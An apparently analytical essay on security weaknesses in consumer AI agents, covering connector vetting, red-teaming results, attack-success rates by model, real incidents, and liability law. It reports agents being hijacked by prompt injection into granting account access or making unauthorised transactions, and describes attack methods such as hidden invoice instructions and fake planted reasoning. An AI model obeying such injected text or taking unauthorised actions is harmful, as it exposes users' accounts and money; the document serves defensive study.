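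A connector links an agent to an outside service. Anthropic's *Connector verification* divides connectors for Claude into those that Anthropic has reviewed for quality and security, "community" ones that have passed only automated checks, and custom ones that users add without any review. Claude warns the user before connecting a community connector. But Anthropic cautions that developers can change a connector's tools at any time, so even a reviewed connector may have changed since its review.

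Amazon's Alexa had a similar problem with its voice apps. Koc and colleagues cite a study of more than 90,000 of them, which found that vetting was weak and that developers were changing the software on their servers after approval.

Sheasha writes that Meta built Muse's first connectors with the companies whose services they access. Dominguez reports that Meta opened the system to any developer with an API within two weeks of launch. Muse can also write its own connectors. A store can't inspect a connector in advance if Muse writes it for a single user, so Meta has to rely on Sentinel and the limits on the virtual machine.

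### What stores could demand

A store could test for prompt injection by creating test accounts, sending them hostile emails and seeing what the agent does. In its *MCP server listing requirements* for a marketplace of business software, HubSpot already requires a low risk of data theft and of "tool poisoning", in which someone hides instructions in a tool's description. Even a short test can expose a very weak agent. If attacks succeed 66% of the time, as they did against ChatGPT Atlas in SOPBench, at least one of ten independent attempts will almost certainly succeed.

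Certifying a strong agent takes more work. Zero successes in 300 independent attempts would suggest a true success rate below about 1%, with 95% confidence, but only for attacks like those in the test. If each attempt cost 20 cents, weekly tests would cost about $3,100 a year per agent. The store would have to keep changing the attacks so that vendors couldn't train their models to recognise them. It would also need to repeat the test whenever the model changed, even if the app hadn't.

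Apple and Google control what an app can reach on the phone, but the mail provider issues the token that gives an app access to a mailbox. Google already requires outside apps to pass a review, and in many cases a separate security assessment, before they can use its broadest Gmail permissions. An app store could add its own rule and reject agents that request more mailbox access than their job needs.

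Meta similarly advises developers who connect agents to its business tools to grant read-only access unless the agent needs to make changes. Add-on stores could also require that add-ons be kept separate from one another. UW Security and Privacy Research Lab's *Security, Privacy, and Safety for Agentic AI Systems* describes IsolateGPT, a 2025 design that runs each third-party app in isolation from the others.

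Apple already lets developers stage the rollout of an automatic update over seven days, to 1% of users on the first day, then 2%, 5%, 10%, 20%, 50% and 100%. If an update for 10 million users has a serious flaw and the developer halts it after three days, exposure is about 800,000 user-days. If the developer had released it to everyone at once and everyone had updated immediately, exposure would have been 30 million user-days.

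This option is voluntary and covers only updates, so it wouldn't have slowed Muse's launch. A store could cap an agent's first downloads at 100,000 until outside researchers had tested it. But the vendor could send everyone else to its website and still change the model for all users at once. The store would also have to make the vendor roll out server changes in stages, which would be hard to verify from outside.

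### Gatekeepers with products of their own

The companies best placed to impose these rules also compete with the agents they would review. Google runs Play and the Chrome Web Store and makes Gemini, and Apple runs the App Store and makes Siri. They have a good reason to look hard for flaws in rival agents, as Brave did with Comet, but also a reason to reject a rival for a weakness they tolerate in their own products.

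Commission can make an app store too lenient. Apple, for example, would lose income if it removed a popular agent. A Muse subscription costs more on an iPhone than on the web, probably because of Apple's cut.

A platform's restrictions can serve both security and the company's own interests, as when Apple kept Flash off the iPhone. OpenAI's plugin rules also mix the two. The ban on collecting passwords clearly protects users, while the ban on selling digital subscriptions through plugins does much less for their security. Plugins must also offer something that ChatGPT doesn't already do, which could keep out a safer version of a built-in feature.

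Developers who think a store has treated them unfairly usually have to appeal to the store itself. Apple received 26,305 appeals against app removals in 2025 and restored 423 apps. Apple says most of the removals involved fraud or illegality, which would explain the low success rate, but outsiders can't easily check individual decisions.

Websites, like app stores, can block agents. In September 2026, Amazon stopped Muse from shopping on its site, citing data security concerns, according to Dominguez. It had already sued Perplexity in November 2025 over purchases made through Comet. The security concern is reasonable, since an agent logged in as a customer could see their address and order history, and a hijacked one might place orders. By blocking Muse, Amazon reduces that risk without waiting for Meta to fix anything.

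But Amazon also has its own shopping assistant and sells advertising that an outside agent could ignore. A customer couldn't tell whether Amazon was blocking an agent for security or to keep out a competitor. Amazon could make its security case more convincing by publishing its security requirements for outside agents, admitting the agents that meet them, and holding its own assistant to them.

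## Is the security debt of AI agents being paid down?

Vendors have eliminated part of the security debt. They fix most ordinary bugs soon after someone reports them, and the best models of late 2026 resist prompt injection far better than those of 2025. Vendors are slower to fix excessive permissions and missing separation, and new features keep adding to the debt.

### What would count as repayment

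A count of repairs isn't enough. If a vendor fixes 40 flaws and then releases a feature with 50 new ones, it has more debt than before:

debt now = debt at launch − debt repaid + debt added since

Nobody can fill in this equation for an agent, because nobody knows how many flaws it had at launch. Four measurements can stand in for it:

- **Old flaws.** Researchers who search as hard as before find fewer flaws that date from the launch.
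- **Repair times.** The vendor takes less time to get from a report to a fix that works.
- **Attack success.** An equally skilled attacker, with the same number of attempts at the same tasks, succeeds less often.
- **Exposure.** Fewer user-days pass while flaws are open.

A vendor's repair time can fall while its users' total exposure rises. If the vendor halves its repair time while its user base grows tenfold, total exposure is five times as high.

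### How fast ordinary software improves

*Milk or Wine* (Ozment and Schechter, 2006) examined whether software becomes more secure with age. The study covered 7.5 years and fifteen versions of OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers are known for their attention to security, and traced each reported vulnerability to the version that introduced it. Sixty-two percent of the vulnerabilities were already present when the study period began. Reports of these old flaws became less frequent over time, so the old code was improving, but slowly. The median old flaw took at least 2.6 years to be found.

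At that rate, about 94% of the flaws in an agent at launch would remain three months later. Meta has probably fixed Muse's flaws faster, since Muse attracts more researchers than OpenBSD did and Meta pays them well. But a few months of bug reports can't have cleared most of a large product's original flaws.

Later work found even longer lifetimes. *How Long Do Vulnerabilities Live in the Code?* (Alexopoulos et al., 2022) estimated that a vulnerability in large open-source projects survives for about four years on average. The average was about two years for Chromium and seven for OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library. The average age of vulnerabilities when fixed also rose over time, partly because the code itself was getting older.

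Google reduced Android's security debt faster by writing more of its new code in programming languages that prevent memory errors, a common source of serious flaws, while leaving most of the old code alone. In 2024 it reported that memory errors had fallen from 76% of Android's vulnerabilities in 2019 to 24%. Old flaws were already being found and fixed gradually, so the total fell once Google added fewer new ones.

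Ordinary companies do worse. In 2025 Veracode put the average time to fix a flaw at 252 days, up from 171 five years earlier. In its 2026 report, the share of applications with flaws more than a year old had risen again, to 49%. Veracode sells security testing, so it benefits when companies worry about their backlog, and its customers may not be typical. Still, security debt in business software seems to grow by default.

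### How Zoom repaid its debt in 2020

The video-call company Zoom shows how a company can make a determined effort to reduce its security debt. Its daily meeting participants rose from about 10 million in December 2019 to more than 200 million in March 2020, when the pandemic sent people home. Strangers broke into lessons and meetings. Journalists and researchers found that Zoom's "end-to-end" encryption was not end-to-end, because Zoom held keys that could unlock the calls. New York City's education department told its schools to stop using the product.

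On 1 April 2020 Zoom's chief executive, Eric Yuan, announced that the company would stop developing new features for 90 days and move its engineers to security and privacy. Within days, Zoom turned on passwords and waiting rooms by default for free users, which kept out most uninvited guests. At the end of April it released a version with stronger encryption, and a month later it required everyone to upgrade. Real end-to-end encryption took longer. Zoom bought Keybase, an encryption company, and at first planned to offer the feature only to paying customers. After protests it agreed to include free users, and a preview reached both groups in October.

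The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) announced a settlement with Zoom in November 2020. The agency alleged that Zoom had misled people about its encryption since at least 2016. It also objected to software that Zoom had secretly installed on Macs in 2018 to bypass a safeguard in Apple's browser. Zoom agreed to run a security programme, check its updates for flaws before release, and have an outsider assess the programme every two years for 20 years. Zoom paid no fine. Two of the five commissioners voted against the settlement, partly because it gave users nothing.

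Zoom had already made most of the visible repairs by the time the FTC acted, so losing schools and other customers probably did more than the FTC to start the work. The settlement made the company continue after the publicity had faded. Even so, in 2022 Patrick Wardle, who later found the flaw in Muse's Mac app, showed that a program already on a Mac could use Zoom's updater to take full control of the computer. Zoom's first fix had left another way to do this.

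Zoom's feature freeze matters most for the comparison with agents, because it kept the company from adding security debt while it fixed existing problems. Meta did roughly the opposite with Muse. It released the Mac app nine days after the launch and opened its connectors to outside developers within two weeks.

### Ordinary bugs

Agent vendors can fix implementation debt very quickly. Meta fixed the Mac flaw in far less than Veracode's 252 days. But Perplexity needed several attempts to block the Reddit attack on Comet, and Manifold says that Claude's Chrome extension remained open to hijacking after repeated warnings.

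Published repair times also make vendors look faster than they are. Researchers usually wait for a fix before they publish, and a vendor is more likely to announce a one-day repair than a six-month one. Vendors would have to publish the date of every vulnerability report and every fix for anyone to calculate a fair average.

Companies also don't reliably learn from one another's bugs. In the summer of 2025, private ChatGPT conversations appeared in search results because users had ticked a box that let search engines list their shared chats. OpenAI removed the option almost immediately. More than a year later, Meta launched Muse with shared links that outsiders could collect from commercial databases. The technical cause was different, but studying OpenAI's mistake would have given Meta good reason to test what happened to its own links.

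Vendors are fixing security flaws as they are discovered. It is unknown whether the number of hidden flaws is falling, but a fall would be surprising because the products are young and still changing.

### Permissions and separation

Fortune (2025) quoted the security researcher Charlie Eriksen as warning that people give AI browsers the authority to act for them even though the products were built without "strong isolation or a clear permission model". Vendors have since added some of these protections.

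OpenAI built a check called Safe Url. According to Blockchain News, if ChatGPT or Atlas is about to send information from a conversation to a third party unexpectedly, the check either blocks the transfer or shows the user exactly what would be sent and asks for confirmation. This repays design debt because the check can work even when an attack has fooled the model. But it doesn't protect against attacks that leak no data, such as hijacking an agent to buy the wrong thing. And if Safe Url mainly examines web addresses, as its name suggests, it may miss data that an agent types into an ordinary form, which is how Atlas leaked data in SOPBench.

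Vendors have also restricted what agents can do, but often only as an option. In February 2026 OpenAI introduced Lockdown Mode, which limits ChatGPT's browsing to stored copies of pages and blocks several other ways data could leak. It was first available to organisations, not consumers. OpenAI also recommends running Atlas's agent logged out whenever a task doesn't need the user's accounts. Both measures work well for the people who use them, but those people are probably few and unusually careful. Meta protected everyone by suspending shared conversations, but this was a minor feature that Muse can easily do without.

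An experiment shows how much a structural fix can achieve. In *The Agent Clicks Approve*, Hossen (2026) gave browser agents routine office tasks, such as summarising a page about a billing export. A note on the page claimed that the work was blocked until someone cleared an "access review". In all 73 attack runs, the agents followed a link and gave a stranger's app access to the user's account or, in a second version, registered a web address that would receive the account's billing events. They never did either when the note was harmless.

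Hossen then told one of the models, Claude Haiku 4.5, that only the user's task could authorise such an approval, but seven of ten attacks still worked. Enforcing the limit in the service, outside the model, succeeded. Before the agent starts, the service receives a list of what the user's task permits, and it rejects any request that isn't on the list. The agents were fooled as often as before and sent the unauthorised request in all 70 runs, but the service refused every one. It also let through all 73 approvals that users had asked for.

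The experiment used an open-source agent and an artificial website, so it doesn't give a rate for any commercial product. It also doesn't solve the hard problem of turning a request like "sort out my billing" into an exact list of permitted actions, which a real system would have to do. Websites would have to cooperate too. SOPGuard, the same-origin rule for agents, works without their cooperation, but a browser maker would have to be willing to interrupt its users.

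Many vendors rely instead on telling the model when to ask for confirmation. OpenAI tested this in realistic workplace apps, using tasks with ambiguous instructions and confusing permissions. It reduced harmful or unauthorised outcomes from 18.8% to 8.0% of runs for GPT-5.6 Sol, but only from 3.4% to 3.0% for the newer GPT-6 Astra. In the default setup, Astra still made unauthorised transactions in 4.3% of runs. The tests were deliberately difficult, so ordinary users should see far fewer mistakes, but an instruction to the model does not block an action as Hossen's check does.

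Vendors have added checks around the access their agents already had but have seldom removed any of it. They have also added new access: Chrome's agent can now type into pages, and Muse can reach files and messages on the Mac. The design debt of existing features is probably shrinking, but the total debt may well be growing. Browser makers had the same problem with plugins until they confined and then removed them.

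### How OpenAI hardens Atlas

In December 2025, OpenAI described its main method of reducing robustness debt. It used reinforcement learning to train a language model to attack the Atlas agent, rewarding the model for successful attacks so that it gradually learned what works.

OpenAI's attacker starts with a goal, such as making the agent send an email the user never asked for. It writes a hostile text and sends it to a simulator, which runs the agent and returns a full record of the agent's actions and reasoning. The attacker uses this record to revise the text, and may try several versions before settling on a final one. It has an advantage over real criminals, because outsiders never see the agent's reasoning.

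When the attacker finds a new kind of attack that works, OpenAI trains the agent to ignore it and carry on with the user's task. Its engineers also study the attack for weaknesses outside the model, such as gaps in monitoring or in the model's safety instructions. The attacker then tries to break the improved agent. If OpenAI notices criminals using a new technique, it can add that to the process too. By the time of the post, OpenAI had sent all Atlas users a model retrained in one round of this process.

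The method finds attacks that people had missed, some of them dozens of steps long. But OpenAI, which sells one of these agents, compares prompt injection to online scams and writes that it is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'".

The post gives no attack success rate, before or after the update. It also omits how many attacks the system had found, how long Atlas had been vulnerable to them, and whether anyone outside OpenAI had used them. A reader could tell that the company was working hard on the problem but not how much safer Atlas had become.

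OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) reported some numbers seven months later. GPT-Red is a much larger automated attacker, which OpenAI trained alongside the models it was attacking so that each side had to keep improving. It broke GPT-5.1 in 84% of a set of scenarios it hadn't trained on, compared with 13% for human attackers. It also got a real AI-run vending machine in OpenAI's office to cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents and cancel another customer's order.

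OpenAI then used GPT-Red to train GPT-5.6. One kind of attack, which plants fake reasoning for the model to mistake for its own, had worked on GPT-5.1 more than 95% of the time but worked on GPT-5.6 Sol less than 10% of the time. OpenAI found that this improvement came with no loss of ordinary ability and no increase in needless refusals.

The gap between 84% and 13% is also a reason to be cautious about older tests, because the same model can look fairly secure or highly vulnerable depending on who attacks it.

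### Attack success rates in 2025 and 2026

A fair comparison of two models requires the same test for both. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the safety document for that model, has the longest series of such comparisons, covering two tests that hide instructions in the output of an agent's tools. The table shows the share of attacks that succeeded, calculated from the card's figures for the share resisted.

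| Model | Attacks through connectors | Attacks through search and function calls |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 Thinking | 35.1% | 57.7% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 2.9% | 43.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 0.2% | 30.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | Not given |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.0% | 9.0% |

This is a large improvement in less than a year. But these were known attacks, and a model can learn to resist a known attack and still fall for a new one. GPT-5.5 had a perfect score for connectors but was also one of the two models that approved a stranger's access in all of Hossen's attack runs.

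OpenAI dropped both tests from the card for GPT-6 Astra in September because recent models had "saturated" them, meaning the scores were too high to be informative. That is clearly true of the connectors test, but GPT-5.6 Sol still failed 9% of the time on the other test, so one more result would have been useful.

The replacement is GPT-Red. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that GPT-Red's indirect attacks, which reach the agent through outside content, succeeded 3.77% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra's card gives a success rate of 0.21%. The security firm Gray Swan tested the same two models for OpenAI with 1,810 attacks from its public contests. PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach* tested both models and 20 others on long office tasks in which an attacker tries to steal data or plant ransomware.

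| Test | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-Red, average per attempt | GPT-5.6 Sol, 3.77% | GPT-6 Astra, 0.21% |
| Gray Swan, at least one success in 15 attempts | GPT-5.6 Sol, 27.0% | GPT-6 Astra, 8.5% |
| PromptArmor | GPT-5.6 Sol, 33.3% | GPT-6 Astra, 7.6% |
| PromptArmor | Muse Spark 1.1, 38.6% | Muse Wonder, 15.2% |
| PromptArmor | Grok 4.5, 91.4% | Grok 4.7, 33.3% |
| PromptArmor | Kimi K3, 31.4% | Kimi K3.1 Pro, 50.0% |

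Only figures in the same row, or from PromptArmor's test, can be compared directly. GPT-5.6 Sol's rate ranges from about 4% to 33%, depending on the test. Astra does better on all three tests, with an improvement of about eighteenfold on OpenAI's own test and three- to fourfold on the two run by outsiders. OpenAI trained Astra to resist GPT-Red, so it isn't surprising that Astra does best against it.

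The outside tests also have weaknesses. Gray Swan's attacks dated from April or earlier, so nobody had designed them to beat Astra. PromptArmor sells protection against these attacks and tested models in business tasks, not finished consumer products. Still, its results show that security doesn't always improve between versions, since Moonshot's newer Kimi model did considerably worse than the older one.

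How much safer a new model appears depends heavily on the attack used to test it. For its 2025 technical report on Gemini 2.5, Google used several automated attacks to try to extract private information. One succeeded 98.4% of the time against Gemini 2.0 Flash and 53.6% against Gemini 2.5 Flash. Another fell from 67.2% to 4.2%, a result that on its own would have made the newer model look almost safe.

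Anthropic's figures are the easiest to misread as a trend, because the tests differed in the attacks, the safeguards and the software the agent was using. In August 2025, Anthropic reported that attacks on its Chrome extension succeeded 23.6% of the time without safeguards and 11.2% with them. That November, it reported a success rate of about 1% for attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 in a browser, and added that even 1% was a meaningful risk. According to SuperAlign's summary of Anthropic's system card, a single attack on the next model, Opus 4.6, succeeded about 18% of the time when the agent operated a desktop without safeguards. In a restricted coding environment, Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts.

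Defences also tend to look strongest in their designers' own tests. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), by a team that included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, tested twelve published defences against prompt injection and similar attacks, using methods tailored to each defence. Its attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them, whereas most of the original papers had reported attack success rates close to zero.

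### What does a score of 97.13% mean?

In October 2026, several outlets reported that GPT-6 Sol, the model behind ChatGPT's paid plans, had scored 97.13% for resistance to indirect prompt injection. Cross (2026), in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*, took the number from a blog's reading of OpenAI's system card. 鲍, in *OpenAI：GPT-6在面对越狱攻击时表现出更强的抵御能力*, attributed it directly to the card, *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (OpenAI, 2026), published on 7 October.

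The score is almost certainly a rate per attempt. According to 鲍, OpenAI used GPT-Red for the test, and its two earlier cards define the GPT-Red result that way. The GPT-5.6 card divides successful attacks by the attacker's queries to the model, and Astra's card also averages over queries.

On that reading, one attempt in 35 succeeds, a failure rate of 2.87%. If an attacker makes ten independent attempts, the chance that at least one works is

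1 − 0.9713¹⁰ ≈ 0.25, or about 25%.

An attacker can send ten hostile emails for almost nothing, so a quarter of the targets could be open to attack even with a score that sounds close to perfect.

This calculation is weak because it assumes that attempts are independent. If the model always failed on 2.87% of tasks and never on the rest, its score would be the same, but ten attempts on a random task would succeed no more often than one. The truth is likely to be between these two cases. At 18% per attempt, the formula gives ten attempts on Opus 4.6 an 86% chance of success. Anthropic's attacker needed 200 attempts to reach nearly 80%, and it got just past 50% with safeguards on. So 25% is probably too high for an average user facing ten attempts by GPT-Red. But criminals don't have to pick tasks at random, and once they find one the model is weak on, they can use it against everybody.

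GPT-Red is also a much better attacker than most criminals, and ChatGPT has protections outside the model. Both make a real break-in less likely than the score alone suggests.

OpenAI's flagship model improved the most, while free users, the company's largest group of users, got the weakest protection. Their model, GPT-6 Luna, scored 95.80%, so it failed 4.20% of the time, twenty times as often as Astra. Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Luna, failed only 2.94% of the time in August, so the new Luna is slightly worse unless OpenAI made the test harder in between. GPT-6 Sol failed 2.87% of the time, down from 3.77% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

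### Growth can outrun better models

Robustness debt per user is falling, at least for people with the best models, but the number of users is rising. Suppose an attacker makes 15 attempts on each of a million users, and 27% of them fall victim, as in Gray Swan's test of GPT-5.6 Sol. That is 270,000 people. If the agent's rate then drops to Astra's 8.5% while its user base grows tenfold, the same campaign claims 850,000. Real campaigns would claim far fewer victims because vendors would notice and block them, but at any scale, a threefold drop in the success rate can't offset a tenfold increase in users.

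Users also tend to connect their agents to more services over time. An agent that could only read mail in September may be able to pay for things by December, so a successful attack does more harm even if attacks succeed less often.

### Real attacks and demonstrations

Nearly all the publicly known attacks on consumer agents are demonstrations by researchers. Articles about the danger often don't clearly distinguish these from real attacks. Cross presents EchoLeak as the clearest example of an attack on a product in use. EchoLeak was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that let a crafted email make Copilot leak confidential data without the user clicking anything. But researchers discovered the flaw, and Microsoft said no customers had been affected. Cross also mentions a $40 million theft from the company Step Finance, while acknowledging that no AI agent was involved.

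Criminals have attacked other kinds of agents. In August 2025 somebody tampered with Nx, a popular set of programming tools, and the altered version contained instructions for AI coding agents on developers' computers to search for passwords and keys. In February 2026 an attacker stole the publishing credentials of Cline, a coding assistant, apparently by planting instructions in text read by an AI agent that sorted bug reports. The attacker used the credentials to release a version of Cline that installed OpenClaw on about 4,000 computers without the users' permission. The malicious skills on ClawHub were closer to an attack on ordinary consumers, though most of them tricked people into installing malware and didn't need to manipulate the model.

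These cases suggest that criminals target agents with valuable access and weak barriers. So far they have mostly attacked software developers, whose agents can run commands and whose computers hold keys to other systems. A consumer agent with access to a mailbox and a payment card is also a valuable target.

Few victims are known, but this is only mildly encouraging because people may never notice that an agent has leaked their data. OpenAI says it looks for attacks across its products worldwide. It has the data to count how many attacks it finds and how many succeed, but its post on Atlas included neither number.

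## Who bears the losses, and which rules would shift them to the vendor?

When an attacker steals money through an AI agent, the user may well bear the loss, and the vendor will rarely pay much of it. American law is unclear about who should pay, because the user gave the agent permission to make payments. Two new EU laws put more duties on vendors, but users would not recover money stolen this way under either law.

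### A stolen $2,000

Suppose Dana owes a plumber $2,000 and asks an agent to pay the bill when it arrives. A thief who has broken into the plumber's email account sends the invoice with hidden instructions to pay a different bank account. The agent sends the money there. Dana notices the next morning and calls the bank.

The Electronic Fund Transfer Act of 1978 and its rules, Regulation E, cover debit cards and most electronic payments from consumers' accounts. If the payment counts as unauthorised, Dana loses at most $50 by reporting it within two days and at most $500 by reporting it within 60 days. After that, there may be no limit. The bank must prove that a customer authorised a disputed payment, as the Consumer Bankers Association's *Agentic AI Payments* (2026) explains.

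The rules make an exception when the customer has given someone else the card or login. Under federal regulations (eCFR), a payment by that person counts as unauthorised only if the customer has already told the bank to stop accepting that person's payments. The federal consumer finance regulator's official commentary (CFPB, 2016) applies this to a family member or co-worker who exceeds the authority given. If Dana lends a cousin a debit card for groceries and the cousin buys a television, Dana has to pay for it.

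Lawyers disagree about whether a hijacked agent is like the cousin. Goodwin's *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026) calls disputes between users and banks "largely settled". In its view, people who share their login details must generally accept the resulting payments, whether a person or an AI made them. The Consumer Bankers Association considers the question unclear and lists a compromised agent as one of the open cases. Its doubt is telling because its members would benefit from Goodwin's reading. Lande's *New Reg E Liability* (2026) warns banks that they may be liable for agents' mistakes. Neither Goodwin nor Lande cites a court decision about an AI agent.

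The bank could argue that Dana gave the agent access and the agent made the payment. Dana could reply that the thief made the payment, using the agent as a tool, and that Dana never gave the thief anything. A payment counts as unauthorised if a thief obtained the card or login by fraud, but this thief never held either. Regulation E defines a "person" as a human being or an organisation, so a court might have to decide whether Dana gave access to the agent's vendor.

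The result also depends on how the agent pays:

| Payment method | If the payment counts as unauthorised | If it counts as authorised |
|---|---|---|
| Debit card or bank transfer | Dana loses at most $50 and the bank loses the rest | Dana loses $2,000 |
| Credit card | Dana loses at most $50 | Dana loses $2,000 unless a dispute over the goods succeeds |
| Wire transfer | Dana usually loses $2,000 if the bank followed the agreed security checks | Dana loses $2,000 |

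Suppose the thief instead gets the agent to order a $2,000 laptop from an honest shop with Dana's credit card. Even if the law treats the purchase as authorised, Dana can still dispute the charge if the goods weren't accepted or weren't delivered as agreed. Goodwin notes that the merchant, not the card issuer, bears the loss in practice. Large merchants can use contracts to pass that risk to the agent's vendor, but small ones seldom have the bargaining power.

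Dana might also be able to cancel the laptop order under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which 49 states have adopted. Future of Privacy Forum's *From Chatbot to Checkout* explains that an agent can probably bind its user to a purchase, but the user may be able to cancel it if nobody offered them a chance to prevent or correct an error. This right is useful against an honest shop, but it wouldn't help Dana recover money from a thief who has disappeared.

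### What users agree to

OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), updated in November, make users responsible for what their dots do and for transactions made on their behalf. Users must supervise the agent, monitor their accounts and promptly report errors to the bank or payment provider. OpenAI and the bank could send Dana back and forth, since OpenAI's terms refer users to the bank and the bank may answer that Dana authorised the agent.

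If Dana pursues OpenAI anyway, OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026) limit its total liability to the greater of $100 or what the user paid for the service in the previous twelve months. Someone who had paid $20 a month for three months could recover at most $100, or 5% of the loss. After a full year the maximum would be $240, or 12%. Both shares are below the threshold in the earlier example of a four-week delay, where the vendor waited only if it bore more than about 57% of the harm.

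The terms also require arbitration for most disputes and ban class actions. Users can opt out of arbitration within 30 days of creating an account. They can also take an individual claim to small claims court, which would suit a loss of $2,000, but the liability cap would still be an obstacle. OpenAI's terms apply only as far as the law allows, and the Future of Privacy Forum notes that a court might find it unconscionable to put all the responsibility on the user. Participants at the Consumer Bankers Association's symposium doubted that many consumers would bring small claims against vendors, given the cost and the arbitration clauses.

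Muse buys things through Link, a digital wallet from the payments company Stripe. At shops that don't accept Link, Stripe gives Muse a single-use card number limited to the approved purchase. This stops a thief who steals the number from making further purchases, but it doesn't help if the thief tampered with the purchase before the user approved it.

The contract gives consumers much less protection. Under Stripe's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2026), connecting an agent counts as authorising its transactions, including unintended ones and those caused by bugs or hallucinations. The only exception is for Stripe's own technical failures. The terms also exclude these purchases from Link's protection against unauthorised transactions.

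Such a clause may not decide Dana's rights against a bank. Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Consumer Liability for Unauthorized Transactions Under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act* explains that a bank can't use an agreement to make a customer bear more than Regulation E allows. The Act also voids clauses in agreements with anyone else that waive the rights it gives consumers. But Stripe or a bank could still use the clause as evidence, arguing that Dana had authorised the payment and hadn't waived any right.

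Stripe's *Link Purchase Protections* (2026) provide free insurance on eligible purchases, including some made through Muse, which has separate terms. Stripe can end the programme at any time and owes nothing if the insurer refuses a claim. Eligibility depends on the merchant and the goods, so a payment made directly to a thief seems unlikely to qualify.

Merchants have started to protect themselves too. In March 2026, Target changed its terms so that purchases by a Google Gemini agent count as authorised by the customer who let it act, TechSpot reported. Visa requires agent payment providers to verify the user's instructions, enforce spending limits and keep records, according to Goodwin. Those records could help Dana show that the agent ignored an instruction. Following Visa's rules doesn't protect a vendor from its customers' claims, however. Mastercard has asked whether the retailer, the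 developer or the user should pay for an agent's mistake, and says it is working on standards to settle the question.

### What approval prompts do

A good approval prompt could have prevented Dana's loss. If it had read "Pay $2,000 to an account you have never used before?", Dana might have phoned the plumber. "Approve $2,000?" would have been almost useless, because Dana was expecting a bill for that amount. Stripe's terms define the request a user must review as the amount the agent presents. A careful user could therefore approve a theft unless the screen also shows who will receive the money.

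The same click is also evidence that the user agreed. Goodwin advises vendors and merchants to record what the customer reviewed and authorised, and the Future of Privacy Forum points out that confirmation prompts make customers less likely to be able to cancel a purchase. This is reasonable when the prompt gives people the information they need to decide. Otherwise, the prompt protects the vendor legally while adding very little security for the user. The clearer safety warning that Meta added to Muse in September could also both protect Meta legally and make users safer.

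People do heed some warnings. In *Alice in Warningland* (2013), Akhawe and Felt studied more than 25 million warnings in Chrome and Firefox. Users ignored about a tenth of Firefox's malware and phishing warnings and about a quarter of Chrome's. They ignored a third of Firefox's warnings about faulty encryption certificates and 70% of Chrome's. This range suggests that whether people heed a warning depends heavily on its design and the situation.

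Permission requests did worse in *Android Permissions* (2012), by Felt and colleagues. Only 17% of participants paid attention to permissions when installing an app, and only 3% of online survey respondents answered all three comprehension questions correctly. Permission requests on phones have since changed, so these figures may be out of date.

Repetition makes the problem worse. For *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain* (2015), Bonnie Anderson and colleagues scanned people's brains while showing them security warnings. Activity in visual processing areas dropped sharply the second time people saw a warning, and kept falling after that. Warnings that changed in appearance held attention better. *Tuning Out Security Warnings* (2018), by Vance and colleagues, found a similar pattern in a three-week test of permission warnings on people's phones.

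None of these studies tested agents, and an agent's prompts may be even easier to ignore because nearly all of them will be harmless. Suppose an agent asks 20 questions a day, and one question a year results from an attack. Spending five seconds on each of the year's 7,300 questions would take the user about ten hours, and they would probably still miss the attack. If the agent asked only about payments to new recipients, perhaps twice a week, the user could spend 30 seconds on each and finish in under an hour a year.

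Meta executives said that asking people to approve every small action can lead them to approve without thinking, according to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026). Muse therefore asks about sensitive actions and lets previously authorised, lower-risk ones proceed. Link users can go further by approving a budget and letting the agent handle the rest. The Frontier Model Forum, whose members include agent vendors, accepts that approvals that people passively click through may create only "the illusion of oversight", yet it describes security as a responsibility that users share. Sharing responsibility is fair for choices users understand, such as whether to connect a bank account, but Dana couldn't have been expected to find hidden text in an invoice.

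### Two new EU laws

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act (Regulation 2024/2847) sets security rules for software and connected devices sold in the EU. Manufacturers must assess the risks, ship products with secure default settings and fix vulnerabilities without delay. They must also provide free security updates, normally for at least five years. Where appropriate, products must install these updates automatically unless the user opts out.

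Most of these duties don't apply until 11 December 2027. The reporting duties began on 11 September 2026, and they also cover products that were already on the market. A manufacturer that learns attackers are exploiting a vulnerability must warn the authorities within 24 hours and send a fuller notice within 72 hours. It must file a final report within 14 days of having a fix or workaround. Severe security incidents have similar first deadlines, but the final report is due a month after the 72-hour notice. The manufacturer must also tell affected users.

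These reports wouldn't reveal most of the security debt that researchers found in 2026. A flaw like the one in Muse's Mac app, with no known attacks, wouldn't count as actively exploited. The reports go to authorities, so the public may not see them.

The Act covers some hosted agents. Its definition of a product includes remote processing that the manufacturer designed, or had designed, and that the product needs to perform one of its functions. The Act would therefore almost certainly cover a phone app whose agent runs on the vendor's servers, along with those servers, but probably not an agent that people reach only through a website. It also applies only if the vendor offers the product in the EU, and Meta's published user count for Muse covered only the United States and Canada.

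From December 2027, products must also have no known exploitable vulnerabilities when they go on the market. Taken literally, this requirement could ban every agent, because every vendor knows that its model will sometimes obey a hostile instruction. But the Act ties the requirement to the manufacturer's risk assessment, which may allow a model whose remaining weakness can do little damage. How regulators interpret the requirement could affect robustness debt more than any other part of the Act.

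The new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) lets people claim compensation from the maker of a defective product without proving negligence. It expressly treats software as a product, including software used over the internet, so it covers hosted agents. EU countries must put it into national law by 9 December 2026, and it applies to products placed on the market after that date. An agent released earlier would normally remain under the old rules, but a later update that substantially changes it could bring it under the new ones.

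A maker can often defend itself by showing that a defect didn't exist when it released the product. The directive removes this defence when the maker controls the product's updates and the defect comes from an update, or from the lack of one needed to keep the product safe. It also bars contracts from excluding or limiting this liability, and the maker can't reduce what it owes just because a criminal exploited the defect.

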